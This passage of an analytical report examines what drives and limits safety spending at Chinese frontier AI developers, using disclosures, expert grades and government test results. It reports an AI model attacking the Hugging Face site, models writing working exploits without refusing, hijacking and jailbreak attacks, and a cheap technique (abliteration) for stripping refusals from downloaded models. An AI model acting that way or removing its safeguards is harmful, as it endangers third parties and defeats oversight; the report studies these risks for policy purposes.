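# What makes Chinese frontier AI developers spend on safety, and what could make them spend more

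## What counts as safety investment, and why might a developer neglect it?

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time before release that an AI developer uses to keep its models from causing harm. It competes with other work for the same resources, since chips running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time. Chinese companies now train models close to the most capable in the world, and they release many of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers rarely publish a safety budget, so outsiders have to infer spending from disclosures, test results and the occasional announced sum.

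### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models near the most capable of their time. Among the Chinese companies that fit this description, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large technology groups that can fund models from older businesses such as online retail, video, games and search. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are start-ups that depend on investors.

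Investor support has been unsteady. Z.AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late November, Z.AI's shares had lost more than 85 per cent from their June peak and MiniMax's had fallen below their issue price, according to The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Moonshot still planned to list in early 2027. StepFun, which the city of Shanghai had helped to fund, halted its listing plans after anti-corruption investigators turned to the city's party chief, according to two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026). DeepSeek did better, raising about 100 billion yuan, if the unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* are right.

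The groups and start-ups are not fully separate, mainly because Tencent invests in several of the start-ups. It has a stake in StepFun, and registration records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list it among DeepSeek's new backers. It also backs Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026).

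### One word for two kinds of work

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in AI it covers two kinds of work that have little in common. Content safety aims to keep a model's output within Chinese law and political rules, and free of ordinary harmful material. Frontier safety aims to prevent extreme harm from capable models, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, or loss of human control.

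One sample test question for content safety asks about the democratisation of Taiwan. When researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, put it to a model from Z.AI, the model answered that no such process existed. That answer would probably pass by the standards of the test set the question came from.

The frontier example also comes from Z.AI, which in August 2026 launched GLM-5.3, a model good enough at finding software flaws to be useful to attackers as well as defenders. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes the staged release that followed, in which access comes in steps with testing between them. Users of Z.AI's coding products got the model first, with selected security partners and then outside programmers to follow. Part of Z.AI's safety investment was time, since it planned to publish the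 weights last, about two weeks after launch, once it had tested whether the model's safety training held up.

A model can give the officially approved answer about Taiwan and still write working attack code. But controlling content and preventing dangerous misuse overlap somewhat. The official Chinese list of risks includes promoting terrorism, and a filter that blocks such material might also stop some requests for help with an attack.

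The double meaning has already led to disagreement over what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024 major developers signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on guarding against catastrophe. The China Media Project was unconvinced. Ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to official standards that list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, so the companies probably took *anquan* in the pledge to mean much the same as it does in the standards.

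*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022. Since then, a growing number of senior academics close to government have argued for attention to catastrophic risks. If a company announces spending on *anquan* without itemising it, the money may have gone to either kind of work.

### Regulators and test bodies

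Six bodies matter for what follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services, which need a filing (registration, with a security assessment) before launch.
- TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards.
- CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests AI models.
- CnAISDA, an association that launched in early 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim to government support credible.
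- CAISI tests advanced models for the United States government and has published evaluations of DeepSeek's.
- UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government.

### When a developer buys safety

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for one more piece of safety work. It buys more as long as:

*(fall in the chance of an incident × loss the developer itself would bear) + sales or permissions gained > direct cost + value of the release time lost*

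The loss in this rule includes only what the developer itself would suffer, through lawsuits, fines, departing customers or a ban. If somebody uses a model to shut down a hospital, patients suffer most of the harm, and from society's point of view all of it counts. A start-up's loss is also capped, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Tencent and Alibaba have more to lose because they have other large businesses. The rule still applies to a founder who cares about harm to strangers, but that founder would count more of the loss.

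"Sales or permissions" covers the benefits a developer gets from safety work other than preventing incidents. For example, a bank might buy only tested models, or a regulator might refuse to let a developer launch an untested one.

In an invented example, a test programme costs 10 million yuan and delays release by 10 days. Each day of delay costs the developer 1.5 million, so the full cost is 25 million. The programme cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An incident would do 5 billion yuan of harm, of which the developer would bear 200 million. No customer or regulator asks for the programme, so it brings in no sales or permissions.

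Society would gain one per cent of 5 billion, or 50 million, which is twice the programme's cost of 25 million. The developer would save only one per cent of 200 million, or 2 million, so it does not buy the programme.

A lever is a policy or market measure meant to change how much a developer chooses to spend on safety. In the example, one lever is a liability law, which could raise the developer's share of the loss to 1 billion yuan. The other is for several developers to share one set of tests, which would cut the direct cost to 2 million yuan and the delay to 3 days, for a total cost of 6.5 million yuan.

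| Situation | Developer's gain (yuan) | Developer's cost (yuan) | Does the developer buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lever | 2 million | 25 million | No |
| Larger share of the loss | 10 million | 25 million | No |
| Shared tests | 2 million | 6.5 million | No |
| Both levers | 10 million | 6.5 million | Yes |

Neither liability nor shared tests alone would get the developer to invest in safety, but the two together would. Without shared tests, liability would be enough only if the developer bore more than 2.5 billion yuan, half of all the harm. With shared tests, anything above 650 million yuan would be enough.

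The sales-and-permissions term can also be enough by itself to justify the tests. A contract that depends on them would do so if it brought in a little over 23 million yuan of profit. So would a regulator prepared to hold back an untested model for 16 days, which at 1.5 million yuan a day comes to 24 million. Content safety in China is roughly in this position. A public service cannot launch without its filing, so the permission is worth as much as the service, and developers have a clear reason to pay for whatever the filing requires.

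This all depends on how large the developer believes the danger is. If its managers think the programme would cut the chance of an incident by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a full point, the gain with both levers in place shrinks from 10 million to 1 million, and the developer again declines the programme.

### A diagnosis to test

Julia Chen has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to Roots of Progress' profile *Julia Chen*. In May 2026 she published *Why Chinese companies aren't investing in frontier AI safety* on her blog, Inferential Gap. She rejects the idea that Chinese industry has a weak safety culture across the board, citing its record in aviation and nuclear power. Her own explanation has three parts, and although she gives no formula, each part bears on a different piece of the rule.

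Chen thinks one reason is that people at Chinese developers take extreme risks less seriously, which would reduce the benefit they expect from any test. Many of the researchers she spoke to found catastrophe far-fetched. Some thought current models were too weak to be dangerous and trusted the government to step in if that changed. Researchers sometimes cited the zero-covid controls as a reason for confidence. Chen warns that her sample was small and that the answers seemed more instinctive than considered.

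She also cites a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, against 42 per cent in the United States. This is weak support, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it tested for whether it could help someone make bioweapons, and the general public does not set a developer's budget. A better check would be whether developers whose leaders openly accept the risk spend more than the others. If they don't, disbelief in the risk is probably not what holds spending down.

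Chen also claims that hardly anyone outside the companies gives them a reason to act. In the English-speaking countries, philanthropists paid for a community of safety researchers and campaigners. That community supplied staff who care about safety, made it harder for companies with poor safety records to hire, and helped bring about state laws in California and New York. Chen sees no equivalent pressure in China. Its binding rules deal with other risks and do not require dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm, not whether it refuses when asked. On Chen's account, a developer would bear little of the loss from such harm and gain few sales or permissions by preventing it.

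If Chen is right, developers should do visibly more safety work where a customer, an investor or a foreign regulator asks for it. Chen herself predicted that several Chinese companies would hurry to meet the European Union's requirements for the most capable models before enforcement began in August 2026.

The remaining claim is that developers that trail their American rivals and are short of chips give up more when they divert time or computing power to safety. Leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have named scarce computing power as a main reason Chinese models lag. Some safety work needs a lot of computing power. Chen gives the example of a system that OpenAI uses to apply its safety policies while a model is in use, which has taken up to 16 per cent of the total computing power for some launches.

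A shortage of computing power better explains why developers skip large-scale testing than why they publish no results. Inferential Gap found no safety test results in any of the recent release documents it reviewed from leading Chinese developers. Writing up a result takes almost no computing power, so either the developers had few results to write up or they saw no advantage in publishing them. If scarcity explains the neglect, the developers with the most chips should also do the most for safety, other things being equal.

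Chen says she is uncertain how much weight each constraint deserves. The American comparison, on which much of her case rests, also has a problem. According to the podcast episode The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the gap. The other American developers look much like the Chinese ones. Safeguards are only a rough guide to spending, but these other American developers work among the same campaigners and can hire from the same pool of safety researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do little better than Chinese developers, the presence of campaigners and safety researchers explains less than Chen supposes, and trailing the leaders, as many American companies also do, may explain more.

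## How much do Chinese developers spend on safety, as far as outsiders can tell?

Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how much Chinese developers spend on safety. Outsiders have one rough headcount, a count of published test results, a set of expert grades, and tests of the finished models. Most of this evidence is consistent with low spending on frontier safety, but much of it is also consistent with a developer that tests in private and publishes nothing.

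### Staff and money

The closest thing to a safety headcount comes from the survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades nine developers, three of them Chinese (Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business), and asked each about its safety teams and their technical staff. One company answered that it had a "Safety Center" with "10+" people. That answer is almost certainly Z.AI's, because it appears between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, where Z.AI is listed in the rest of the table. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply.

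The team works on immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and building filters for the live service. Such work can serve both content safety and frontier safety, so even this headcount doesn't separate the two.

If a safety engineer costs Z.AI one million yuan a year, including overheads, ten would cost 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), so the team would cost between 1 and 2 per cent of revenue. The plus sign means the team could be much larger, though, and this rough estimate leaves out computing power, which may well cost more than the staff.

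ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI risk. The department must have staff, but they could be working on either kind of *anquan*.

Company accounts are of limited help in estimating safety spending. Z.AI and MiniMax have to publish theirs because they are listed, but a total for research spending doesn't show what share went to safety. The total might not even be an upper limit on safety spending, because an accountant could reasonably book the cost of running a filter that checks requests on a live service under the cost of serving customers. Announced sums, such as Z.AI's ten-billion-yuan plan, are promises of future spending.

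### Few releases come with a safety result

Developers that spent heavily on testing would probably publish some of the results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported on 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, 31 of them (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1 per cent) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 perhaps had some disclosure that fell short of the firm's standard.

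The standard was fairly easy to meet. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis looked in model cards (the short documents that accompany a model), launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about a named model. The result could concern harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A bare statement that the developer had safety-trained or evaluated the model did not count, but a toxicity score did. A developer could therefore qualify through content safety alone, and some of the 31 may have nothing to do with frontier safety.

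The method also pushes the percentage down, because SemiAnalysis did not credit a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in eight sizes and reported tests only on the largest would have a disclosure rate of 12.5 per cent, while one that ran the same tests but released only the largest size would have a rate of 100 per cent. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by disclosure rate, since they name and divide their versions differently. The 857 also include 116 research models, and some of the releases date from before ChatGPT, when many models were too weak to need much testing.

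SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This second finding avoids the problem with variants. The standard is demanding, because a developer that published tests for only two of the three risks would still fail it. But the finding is better evidence about frontier safety than the 3.6 per cent figure, because it concerns the models that could do the most harm and the tests that would detect the danger.

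Of the 31 results, 22 came out only after launch, which also bears on spending. A developer that tests after launch doesn't delay its release, and delay was the larger part of the cost in the previous section's invented example. Some of the 22 may come from tests that developers ran earlier and wrote up late.

SemiAnalysis does not claim that the other companies ran no tests. DeepSeek, for one, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and has internal systems for managing risk. Arab48 points out that such a description differs from a result that readers can match to a release. A LessWrong post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, makes the harsher claim that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it published the weights of its V3.2 model. That claim and DeepSeek's own account can both be true, because DeepSeek could have tested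 the model without publishing anything about the tests.

CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, records in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* what the company has disclosed about its training data. For example, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A company willing to publish that could presumably also publish a safety score, if it had one and saw some benefit in doing so.

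There is no comparable American figure for the 3.6 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major launches, but SemiAnalysis did not run the same count on all their releases, including small variants. The American rate is probably higher, but this work does not show by how much.

### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute does compare developers across countries. Its July 2026 index uses 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

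| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.AI | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
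| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Nationality explains only part of the ranking. Z.AI and Alibaba finished ahead of the American developer xAI and the French developer Mistral. They also beat Meta on current harms, an area where grades depend heavily on models' scores in standard safety tests.

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks before release. Their models behaved decently, but there was little sign of testing for extreme harm, which is roughly what one would expect from developers that spend mainly on content safety. Consistent with this, the reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership.

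The grades still mostly measure disclosure. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they reveal, which makes it hard to tell whether a developer does little on safety or just discloses little of what it does. A lower grade also doesn't prove that a developer cut its safety spending. Z.AI slipped from D to D- after the winter 2025 edition and DeepSeek from D to F, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since that edition. It stopped collecting evidence two months before Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, so the grades don't reflect that release.

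In the survey, Z.AI reported work that could easily be left out of a count of published results. Before releasing a model, it had retrained it to test whether it could become good at deception or at acting on its own. OpenAI answered that it had run no test of this kind on GPT-5.5. The comparison makes Z.AI look slightly better than it should, because retraining tests matter most for open-weight models. OpenAI had run such tests on its own open-weight model for biological and cyber risks, and Z.AI mentioned neither risk in its answer.

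Z.AI also said it had run a live emergency drill within the past year, had a duty roster staffed around the clock, and had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. All of this takes staff time. The institute cannot verify any of it, and Z.AI confirmed in the same survey that it had no published frontier safety policy.

### What the models themselves suggest

Outsiders can test a released model's behaviour without relying on what its developer discloses. These tests measure the results of safety work, though, and results are only a rough guide to spending.

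CAISI, the American government's testing body, examined Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after its release as an open-weight model in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in 10 longer tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test and much more often than the American ones.

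GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

These results suggest that Z.AI paid for some safety work. The model resists hijacking, which protects paying customers from losing data or money, but it does not refuse to build attacks, though refusing would protect strangers. This resembles the spending rule in the previous section, since a developer that spent only where it expected sales would produce a model much like this one. One model is not enough evidence to show that Z.AI follows that rule. The missing refusals could also have an innocent explanation,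 because security staff need the same skills to defend networks and would find a model that refused such tasks less useful.

Z.AI published scores for coding but none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. A hijacking score would have reflected well on Z.AI, so it more likely left the score out because it had not run the tests, or did not expect buyers to care, than to hide a bad result.

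CAISI's comparison with American models is a poor measure of Z.AI's safety budget in one respect, because it leaves out the safety team's work on filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their makers' filters on. This is a reasonable way to judge an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it gets it without those filters and can also remove its refusals.

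About two weeks after CAISI published those results, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They used two main tests:

- ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it reaches on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, full control over what the target runs, which the strongest models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
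- The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The model trailed the leading American ones, but it could attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had let it in, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days. A developer that matched its safety spending to the danger would have spent more on this model than on a weaker one, but the cyber tests showed no sign of extra spending.

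The assessment was preliminary and did not report on refusals in other areas such as biology. Moonshot may have acted since then, as a late October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter has an item on Kimi curbing cyber offence.

Other tests show that Chinese models differ widely from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports how often models resisted jailbreaks in tests by Holistic AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems. MiniMax's M2 and Claude both scored 100 per cent, and GPT-4.5 scored 97. DeepSeek scored 87 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 42. Holistic AI has a commercial interest in publicity for such tests, and a perfect score may mean only that the attacks were easy.

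Two models from Alibaba scored 84 and 32. The same company made both, so the gap need not reflect a difference in corporate wealth. It may come from the models' ages, their training methods, or how much care each team took. Estimating Alibaba's safety budget from one score would give a very different answer from estimating it from the other.

Concordia AI runs the broadest set of repeated tests. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers worldwide. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40 per cent of the models scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. Models did worse on honesty, with only four scoring above 80 and 30 per cent scoring below 50. Concordia AI treats honesty scores as an early warning for loss of control.

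By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers may have put their effort into preventing misuse because users, journalists and regulators can see a model give a dangerous answer, while hardly anyone outside the company notices when a model misreports its own actions. But research on loss of control is also less mature, so a developer could spend a good deal on it without raising its score.

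In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices can rise because models become more capable, even if developers spend as much on safety as before. Concordia AI had also just moved to a new version of its platform, so comparisons with earlier quarters are less certain.

### Which parts of the spending are visible

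Outsiders see some parts of safety investment much better than others.

| Part | Best outside evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Z.AI's answer of "10+" | It is a minimum, and covers content safety too |
| Money | Accounts and announced sums | Research totals can hide the safety share, and plans can change |
| Computing power | Published tests, which prove that some testing took place | Private tests leave no trace, and a short test can produce a long report |
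| Release time | Dates of launch and of publishing the weights | A developer may wait for commercial reasons |

Release time is the easiest to check because both dates are public. Z.AI planned a gap of about two weeks for GLM-5.3 and gave testing as a reason. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days for Kimi K3. But a gap that long could also let a developer sell access on its own servers before other companies can host the same model.

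Z.AI's 2025 revenue averaged about $4 million every two weeks. The two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights probably cost it far less than that in immediate sales, because paying users of its coding products already had the model. It is harder to estimate what Z.AI might lose if a rival published a better open-weight model during those two weeks.

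## Do prices, scarce computing power and open weights leave room for safety?

The two listed start-ups, Z.AI and MiniMax, sell cheap models at a loss. Chips are scarce across the industry, and developers give away the weights of many of their best models. These pressures make some safety work hard to pay for, especially safeguards that use computing power every time a customer sends a request. They do less to explain why a developer would skip one-off tests before release, because these tests can cost very little compared with research spending.

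### Price competition

Much of the pressure on prices comes from DeepSeek. In 2026 it made permanent a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro, a version of the large model it had released in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then cost about 11 times as much as V4 Pro for the text a customer sends and 35 times as much for the text the model returns, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). In September DeepSeek released another cheap model, V4.1 Flash, and shares in MiniMax and Z.AI fell. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times describes a popular chart from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, on which people have marked a "DeepSeek death zone" for rivals that cannot beat DeepSeek on performance or price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have also been cutting prices, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first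 half, loss narrows* (2026).

The table shows how Z.AI and MiniMax did in the first half of 2026. Z.AI's figures come from Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, with the losses and research spending converted from yuan. MiniMax's figures come from the results it published in August (MiniMax, 2026) and the fuller Chinese version (MiniMax, 2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share awards to staff.

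| First half of 2026 | Z.AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | about $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | about $292 million | $293 million |

Z.AI's gross margin had been 50 per cent a year earlier. It fell because the company moved from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access over the internet, which is less profitable. But the online business's margin rose from just below zero to 24.6 per cent, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and by August Z.AI was earning almost as much in a month as it had in the first half. First-half revenue was still about 30 per cent below analysts' forecasts, and the price war has added to doubts about whether Chinese start-ups can make a profit, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026).

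Thin margins matter most for safeguards that run all the time, such as a monitor that reads every request and so needs chips whenever the model does. OpenAI's system for applying its safety policies gives a high estimate of how much computing power such a monitor might need, having taken up to 16 per cent of the total for some launches. For every 100 yuan of online sales, Z.AI spends about 75 on serving customers. If all of that went on computing power and Z.AI added a monitor that took 16 per cent of the new total, its costs would rise to about 90 yuan and its margin would fall from 25 yuan to 10. On the same assumptions, MiniMax's margin would fall from 18 yuan to 2. The real effect would be smaller, because some of these costs are not for computing power and Z.AI's may already include some filtering.

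A test before release is a one-off cost. The hypothetical test programme in the first section cost 10 million yuan, excluding the cost of delay. That is about 0.5% of what Z.AI spent on research and development in six months. Price competition makes the money hard to earn back, but it doesn't make such a programme unaffordable.

Suppose two developers offer models with the same benchmark scores at the same price, but one has spent 10 million yuan testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A buyer who compares only price and scores has no reason to prefer that model, so the tests bring in no extra sales. If the developer that ran the tests raises its price to cover them, the buyer goes to its rival. If it keeps its price, it needs about 41 million yuan of extra sales to recover the money at Z.AI's online margin, or 56 million at MiniMax's.

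Publishing the results would help only if buyers cared about them. Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay more for safeguards against biological misuse, because most victims of an attack would not be customers. Protection against hijacking benefits the buyers themselves, so price competition should do less damage to that work than to work on biological misuse.

### Computing power

A developer can use its chips to train the next model, to answer customers or to test the model it has. During a test the model reads a task and writes a response, much as it would for a customer. A simulated cyber attack can involve a long chain of such steps, and testers have to repeat it because the model may fail once and succeed the next time. If they find a problem, the developer needs more chip time to retrain the model and test it again.

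Chinese developers have to ration their chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that fewer and weaker chips limit the number and size of the training and customer workloads companies can run at once. Z.AI has told investors that scarce computing power is holding back its shift to online services and that shortages at busy times have hurt the quality of its service, Ekonomim reports. A large safety test at a busy time could make those shortages worse, but the same chips may have capacity to spare at quiet times, so a test that could wait would disrupt customers much less.

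Some people in China say that American chip restrictions make AI less safe. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) for the Asia Society, an American institution that studies Asia, describes conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Several people argued that the restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing, and that the United States would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. The report also says that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already found burdensome, rather than as a research priority of their own.

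These people had an interest in saying so. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own listings. Graylin doesn't name the people who made the safety argument, so readers can't tell whether any of them ran tests and had to cut them. But people who want the lists changed aren't the only ones making the argument. Chen made a similar one in Inferential Gap, criticising people who condemn Chinese safety practices and support chip controls without admitting that the controls make safety work harder.

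The two claims from Shanghai are also hard to reconcile. If a laboratory does only the safety work that the rules require, and the rules don't require dangerous-capability tests, extra chips would make those tests easier to run but wouldn't give the laboratory a reason to run them. The chips would probably go into training or serving customers instead.

Many tests also need little computing power. Developers don't publish the cost of a test run. A hypothetical run of 100 long tasks, each tried 10 times at 5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, would use 5 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, it would cost $50,000, less than 0.02 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research and development in six months. Repeating it 100 times on different versions of the model would cost $5 million, still under 2 per cent.

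A useful safety test can be small. CAISI needed only 10 longer tasks to find that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks. The people who design the tasks and read the results may cost more than the chips, especially in biology. Retraining a large model to see whether it can become dangerous and monitoring a busy service both take far more computing power than asking a model questions. A chip shortage is most likely to cut these kinds of work.

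American companies can buy chips that Washington denies to Chinese ones, yet xAI finished behind Z.AI and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. In the previous edition, the institute found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Plentiful chips don't ensure that a company will use them for safety, though they may help somewhat. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American group that tests how easily models can be jailbroken, finds Google's and xAI's models easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Chinese models easier still, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

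The shortage also uses up engineers' time. Graylin reports that adapting models to Chinese-made chips takes extra work, and some of those engineers might otherwise have worked on safety. But he says laboratories have learned to manage the shortage, and his co-author Paul Triolo expects them to have more chips by the end of 2026, both in China and abroad. If scarcity is the main obstacle to testing, developers should start publishing more test results as those chips arrive.

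### Open weights

Developers have good business reasons to give their models away. Selling text models within China brings in little money, according to Graylin and colleagues, so developers increasingly look for customers abroad. MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, according to 卜 (2026) in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. A foreign programmer who might hesitate to send data to a little-known Chinese company can download an open-weight model, try it for free and adapt it. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, describes open weights as central to the international reach of Chinese laboratories. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has since published the weights of some of its main ones.

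Publishing weights can also build a reputation. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The site's staff turned to Z.AI's GLM-5.2 for help with the defence because an American model had refused their requests. This was good publicity for Z.AI, and it shows why a developer might hesitate to make its model refuse more cyber requests.

Developers of open models earn their money largely by hosting them. Running a very large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so many users prefer to pay the developer to run it. Z.AI gets 86.5 per cent of its revenue from online access, although anyone can download most of its models. But other companies can host the same model without having paid to train it, which keeps prices close to the cost of the chips. A developer that pays for a monitor therefore competes with hosts that may not have one. According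 to Ekonomim, Z.AI is considering revenue-sharing deals with foreign cloud companies that would host its open models. Such deals could in principle also require the host to run safeguards.

Once somebody has downloaded a model, the developer can't see what it does, block a dangerous request or take the model back. Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 on its own servers with a filter and a second system that monitored the model's reasoning for signs of cyber misuse, but a downloaded copy has neither. The copy keeps its safety training, but Inferential Gap points to a cheap technique called abliteration, which finds the patterns inside a model that produce refusals and suppresses them without retraining. Z.AI has acknowledged that nobody can guarantee control over every use of a model after its weights are public.

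Releasing a model's weights reduces the benefit of safeguards on the developer's own service, because downloaded copies run outside it. Suppose a filter stops 80 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks. If the model is closed, the filter stops 80 out of every 100. If the model is open and 70 of those requests go to downloaded copies, the filter checks only 30 and stops 24. It prevents less than a third as much harm, and the developer still has to run it on every ordinary customer's request. The true number may be lower than 24, because people planning serious harm have the most reason to download a copy.

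Publishing weights may also reduce the loss a developer expects to bear. The developer has no record of what a downloaded copy did, and victims may never find out which model an attacker used. Chen found that laboratory staff often considered misuse the responsibility of the companies that deploy open models. In the first section's example, the developer would bear 200 million yuan of a 5-billion-yuan incident. If open release cut the developer's share to 50 million, the tests would save it 500,000 yuan instead of 2 million, though the public would benefit just as much.

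The public may gain more from tests on an open model than from tests on a closed one, because the developer can't fix a mistake by withdrawing the model. Safety training also becomes more important, because it is the only protection that comes with the download. Chen welcomed Z.AI's decision to test this training before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but would have preferred no fixed release date. She also noted that Z.AI hadn't said whether it would test the model after deliberate tampering, which is best practice for open releases.

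Inside China, the authorities may be able to undo some of the damage by having a model removed from download sites, putting pressure on cloud companies and perhaps finding an unregistered operator through its electricity use. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who spent two weeks in China in July, thinks confidence in such measures partly explains why Chinese officials and researchers are comfortable with open releases. No other government could recall a model that way, so people abroad would bear more of the risk.

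Developers can still keep some models closed, as Alibaba does. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that Alibaba does so for business reasons and that the government had not pressured them to close their own models. A company that closes a model to protect its sales also regains the ability to monitor it.

### Do developers still lack money?

Lack of money was a better explanation for low safety spending before the summer of 2026. Since then the start-ups have raised very large sums:

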